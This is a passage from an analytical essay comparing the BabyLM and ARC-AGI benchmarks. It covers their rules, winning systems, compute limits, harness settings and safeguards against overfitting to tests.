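| Linzen's proposal | BabyLM |
|---|---|
| Same pretraining text for all models | Required in the two Strict tracks in 2023; since 2024 only the amount is fixed |
| Rankings for smaller amounts of text | A track with 10 million words |
| A ranking for adults' speech to children alone | None, though such speech grew from about 5% of the text in 2023 to 29% in 2025 |
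| Several languages, each learned separately | English only until 2026, then one model for English, Dutch and Chinese |
| Tests written by experts | Some, including BLiMP |
| No fine-tuning on the test suite | True of BLiMP, but not of GLUE or MSGS |
| Results by phenomenon | Available, but averages decide the winners |

Letting teams choose their own text encourages them to find out which text a model learns most from, but a high score may now come from better text rather than a better learner, two causes that Linzen had wanted to separate.

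### What won, and what it cost in computing

The first round attracted 162 models. ELC-BERT won both Strict tracks. It builds on LTG-BERT, a Transformer that combines several known improvements, and it feeds each layer a weighted sum of the outputs of all earlier layers. Warstadt and colleagues ran Llama 2, Meta's much larger language model, on the same tests.

| System | Training text | BLiMP | GLUE | MSGS | Overall |
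|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 2 trillion tokens | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.26 | 0.71 |
| ELC-BERT (Strict) | 100 million words | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.47 | 0.74 |
| Contextualizer (Loose) | 100 million words | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Best baseline (Strict) | 100 million words | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.13 | 0.60 |

ELC-BERT's overall lead over Llama 2 comes from MSGS, which counts for a fifth of the total. Without that test, Llama 2 would have been slightly ahead. The result is still remarkable because earlier research had found that similar models needed more than a billion words before they preferred linguistic features at all.

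ELC-BERT made more than 450 passes through its training text in the Strict track, a total of about 45 billion words, and over 2,000 passes in the Strict-Small track. The rules limited the amount of text but not the amount of computation, so teams with enough computers could make up for the limited text by training on it more times. Warstadt and colleagues admit that hundreds of passes are not a plausible model of how children learn.

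*Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) describes a round with improved text and a new collection of captioned images. The winner, GPT-BERT, also builds on LTG-BERT, but learns both to fill in hidden words and to predict the next word. More computing was again associated with higher scores.

The organizers therefore changed the rules for 2025. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, report that models could be trained on at most a billion words in the Strict track and 100 million in Strict-Small, counting repetitions, which usually means ten passes through the data. They found no strong relationship between the amount of compute used and scores in either track that year, which suggests that the limit worked.

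New methods did less well under the limit than the earlier rounds might suggest. The organizers retrained GPT-BERT with ten passes as a baseline, and its best version averaged 43.5 in the Strict track, compared with 39.0 for the best new system. But in Strict-Small, two new systems reached 42.3, compared with 37.4 for the best baseline. One, MoEP, divides computation among several specialized sub-networks. The other concentrates training on the words that are hardest for it to predict.

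### Whether ideas from child learning helped

In 2023, 13 of the 31 teams tried some form of curriculum learning, which presents easier material before harder material. They sorted sentences by length, word frequency or grammatical complexity, or gradually expanded the vocabulary. Most found no consistent improvement. One team compared many kinds of curriculum under controlled conditions, and none helped across the tests. Curriculum learning was again the most common approach in 2025, but the best systems again came from changes to the architecture or the training objective.

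Children also see what people are talking about and get answers when they speak. Giving models either kind of experience has not helped much so far. No entry beat the organizers' image-and-text baselines in 2024, and the only one submitted in 2025 did considerably worse than the baselines. A new Interaction track in 2025 let a larger language model act as a teacher. In the winning system, the teacher scored the student's stories for coherence, readability and creativity. The system averaged 37.6, just above the track's baseline of 37.3 and well below GPT-BERT.

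These results count against particular methods rather than against drawing on how children learn in general. A participant in the 2024 round takes a more favorable view in The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge*, writing that some inspiration from human language learning can help and that recombining data can partly make up for having little of it. Contextualizer, which won the Loose track in 2023, supports the second point. It built 40 versions of the training data by joining pieces of text from different contexts, which worked better than training on the same samples 40 times. Andreas had also used recombination on SCAN, but his method swapped much smaller fragments.

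Models with higher scores weren't more human-like either. One team in 2023 found no correlation between a model's test scores and how well it predicted measures of human language processing. The 2025 round therefore gave a separate prize for human-likeness, based on tests such as predicting reading times and choosing past tenses for invented verbs. The two prizes in each Strict track went to different systems. In the Strict track, even the human-likeness winner scored only 20.4, while one version of GPT-BERT scored 26.5.

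Wilcox and colleagues conclude from the first round of BabyLM that models can learn robust linguistic generalizations from a human-sized amount of text, but not yet by cognitively plausible means. This supports Linzen's belief that a data limit would give researchers something worthwhile to compete on, but gives less support to the idea that such a contest would lead them to human-like learners. BabyLM did direct research towards methods for small datasets, but the winning entries relied mostly on careful engineering of general-purpose Transformers. The contest also prevented entrants from using more text, the easiest way to raise a score, and later had to restrict repeated training passes over the same text as well.

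*BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) describes the fourth round, which is under way. The organizers added the three-language track and folded the image and interaction tracks into the Strict ones, because the image and interaction tracks had drawn few teams and poor results. Teams can divide 100 million words among English, Dutch and Chinese as they like. The organizers chose Dutch because it is similar to English, and Chinese because it is distant from English, so that researchers can study what carries over between languages. Linzen's leaderboard would have excluded such transfer. The workshop is scheduled for the end of October 2026 in Budapest.

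### Chollet's case for unfamiliar puzzles

When the AI researcher François Chollet introduced ARC in 2019, he argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence. Developers can produce skill by building in knowledge or by using enormous amounts of training data, and the score doesn't show which they did. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills, taking into account what it already knew and how much practice it had.

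ARC tests generalization with puzzles. Each one shows a few colored grids and the grids they turn into, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rule changes from puzzle to puzzle. Solvers need only basic knowledge, such as that objects persist and that things can be counted, so knowing many other facts should help little.

What ARC-AGI tests overlaps with compositional generalization, since a new rule is often a combination of familiar operations. The second version, *ARC-AGI-2*, focuses on such combinations, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). But a solver also has to discover the rule from very few examples, and the third version adds exploration and planning, so a system could fail for reasons unrelated to combining familiar parts.

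### Three versions in seven years

The original puzzles remained mostly unsolved for about five years. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) reports that the 2024 contest raised the best score in the open competition from 33% to 55.5%. Soon afterwards, a preview of OpenAI's o3 did far better than expected on unpublished puzzles. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) concludes from the events of 2024 that progress on the puzzles took more than scaling up the deep learning of the time, and that the field needed a harder version.

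In the 2025 contest on that harder version, 1,455 teams entered and the winner scored 24%. The leading systems used refinement loops, which propose a solution, check it against the examples and revise it until it fits. Teams submitted 90 papers, up from 47 the year before. This is good evidence that the contest directed research towards new methods, at least among its entrants.

General-purpose models still scored higher than the contestants' systems. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 reached 37.6%, and the company Poetiq reached 54% by putting a refinement loop around Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The comparison is unfair to the contestants, who worked under strict computing limits. Poetiq's result also combines both approaches, because a general model proposed the solutions and a purpose-built procedure improved them. By July 2026 Anthropic's Opus 5 had scored 97.5% on the first version and 90.4% on the second.

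*ARC-AGI-3* appeared in March 2026 and replaced the grids with small games that come without instructions. A player has to find out what the controls do and what the goal is. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) says the format changed because the earlier versions tested static reasoning, while games can also measure how much experience a system needs before it succeeds.

The scoring reflects this aim. As The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains, a system that completes a level in $a$ actions, where the human standard is $h$, receives

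$$\min\!\left(1,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^{2}\right).$$

If a person needs 10 actions and the system needs 100, the system scores 1% rather than 10%. A low score can therefore mean that the system failed to solve levels or that it solved them with many more actions than a person needed.

The next table gives scores on the official Standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games, and on setups that use the company's own tools for managing long conversations. The figures for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 come from *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, by the newsletter writer Alberto.

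| Model | Standard harness | With the company's own context management |
|---|---|---|
| All models tested at launch, March 2026 | below 1% | not reported |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | not reported |
| Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's figure) |
| Opus 5, July 2026 | 30.2% | not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The third version therefore lasted less than six months if the last column counts.

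### 62.7% or 99.9%

Both of Astra's scores come from the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, explains how the two setups differ. On the Standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes down. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one step to the next and condenses the conversation when it gets long.

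OpenAI had argued for such a setup in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Since the official setup threw away GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action, the model had to start its thinking again each time. (OpenAI speaks of a tripling, and 38.3% is almost five times 7.8%, so those two figures may not be strictly comparable.)

Chollet largely accepted the argument. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he said general settings available to every customer are fair, but software designed for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format is not. This distinction is sensible because keeping a model's reasoning gives it no information about the rules of a game, whereas Gordon and colleagues' list of interchangeable verbs gave their network part of the answer to SCAN.

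The choice of setup still affected Astra's score more than its reasoning effort did. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than its best result on the Standard harness, 62.7%. The Standard result is the right figure for comparing Astra with other companies' models under equal conditions, while its 99.9% on the Provider Adapter is a better guide to what a customer could get from it. Many news reports compared the 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which mixes results from different setups.

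Astra also played efficiently, needing fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels when run on the Provider Adapter at its highest reasoning effort. The median is an easier standard than the one The Decoder described at launch, the second-best of ten first-time players. But ARC Prize had expected efficiency to keep separating people from machines even after machines could finish the games, and on this measure it no longer does.

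### Whether the systems generalized or the companies prepared

Researchers at Duke University gave Anthropic's Opus 4.6 a hand-made harness for ARC-AGI-3. With it, the model scored 97.1% on a game the researchers knew and 0% on one they didn't. This is an extreme case of the suite-specific gains that ARC-AGI-3 protects against, and a benchmark with only published games would have rewarded it.

Unpublished games offer less protection once companies know what kind of game to expect. Opus 5 was the first leading model that Anthropic developed after the format became public. ARC Prize attributed its lead to stronger logical reasoning. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* suggests that Anthropic may have trained it on similar puzzles, though there is no evidence that the company used the test games themselves.

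The best evidence on whether gains on ARC-AGI-3 generalize comes from Witness, a private set of puzzle games that Guanghan Ning maintains. Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 by much less there than on ARC-AGI-3. In a game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making its first move. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below Opus 4.8. Compositional splits test for this kind of failure. However, the evidence comes from very few games, and Ning's results can't show what data Anthropic used.

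ARC resisted simple shortcuts, and its contests produced new methods. General-purpose systems passed all three versions, faster each time, roughly as Sutton would have predicted. But if companies practiced on similar games, the benchmark influenced what they built, and it is harder to say whether their systems would have passed without that preparation. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence, and notes that the benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the world.

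### What each safeguard protects against

The two contests used several safeguards, each of which protects against a different problem.

| Safeguard | Protects against | Leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private tests | Training on the answers | Training on similar tasks | Outsiders can't check the tests for faults |
| Fixed training text | Winning with more text | Winning with more computing | Excludes the models most people use |
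| Several suites | Fitting the quirks of one suite | Quirks that the suites share | More testing, and arbitrary weights |
| New tests after methods are fixed | Tailoring to known tests | Faults in the new tests | Constant work, and scores that can't be compared over time |
| Results by phenomenon | Averages that hide a failure | Tests that measure the wrong thing | Noisier scores and no clear winner |

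Keeping a benchmark private makes its flaws harder to find, a drawback that is easy to underestimate. Wu and colleagues could read and change the COGS data, which allowed them to discover that its variable names were lowering scores. If Kim and Linzen had kept COGS private, researchers might still be blaming the models' architecture for those lower scores.

A limit on training text also changes what a model can do. The BabyLM organizers wanted to replace fine-tuning with prompts in 2025, but models trained on so little text couldn't reliably learn from examples in a prompt. Earlier research suggests that this ability requires training on billions of words. BabyLM models therefore can't use the prompting methods that solved SCAN and CFQ, so an engineer who relies on those methods would learn little from the contest's rankings.

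Using several suites helps only to the extent that they differ, as the earlier calculation showed. In 2025 Charpentier and colleagues dropped tasks on which models' scores closely followed their scores on another task, which saves computation and loses little information. They also cut the larger fine-tuning tasks to 10,000 training examples after checking that the models' ranking stayed the same.

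Renewing the tests is the most expensive safeguard. For *ARC-AGI-3*, the organizers built more than a hundred games and tested them on about 500 people, who received $115 for a 90-minute session plus a bonus for each game they completed. At one session each, these payments come to at least $57,500. Testing models adds to the cost, and a single run of Astra cost between about $17,000 and $50,000. BabyLM renews its tests more cheaply by taking most of its hidden tasks from published research, but teams get these tasks before the deadline and so still have some time to adjust to them.

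Reporting a separate score for each phenomenon takes little effort and would have helped readers of COGS, whose average mostly reflects the lexical cases. Getting people to look at the separate scores is harder. BabyLM's two prizes in 2025 helped a little by making one trade-off visible. In Strict-Small, the winner on language tasks scored 58.3 on those tasks and 8.4 on human-likeness, while the winner on human-likeness scored 53.2 on language tasks and 31.5 on human-likeness.

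The most useful evaluation of compositional generalization would combine a fixed training text with tests released after training. Fixed text lets researchers check that a combination is new, and a test released after training can't have shaped the method. BabyLM comes closest to offering both, but its organizers check only for individual words. In 2023 they removed any test example containing a word that appeared fewer than twice in the Strict-Small training text. They could search the same text for combinations of words and structures, and keep the examples whose combinations never appear.
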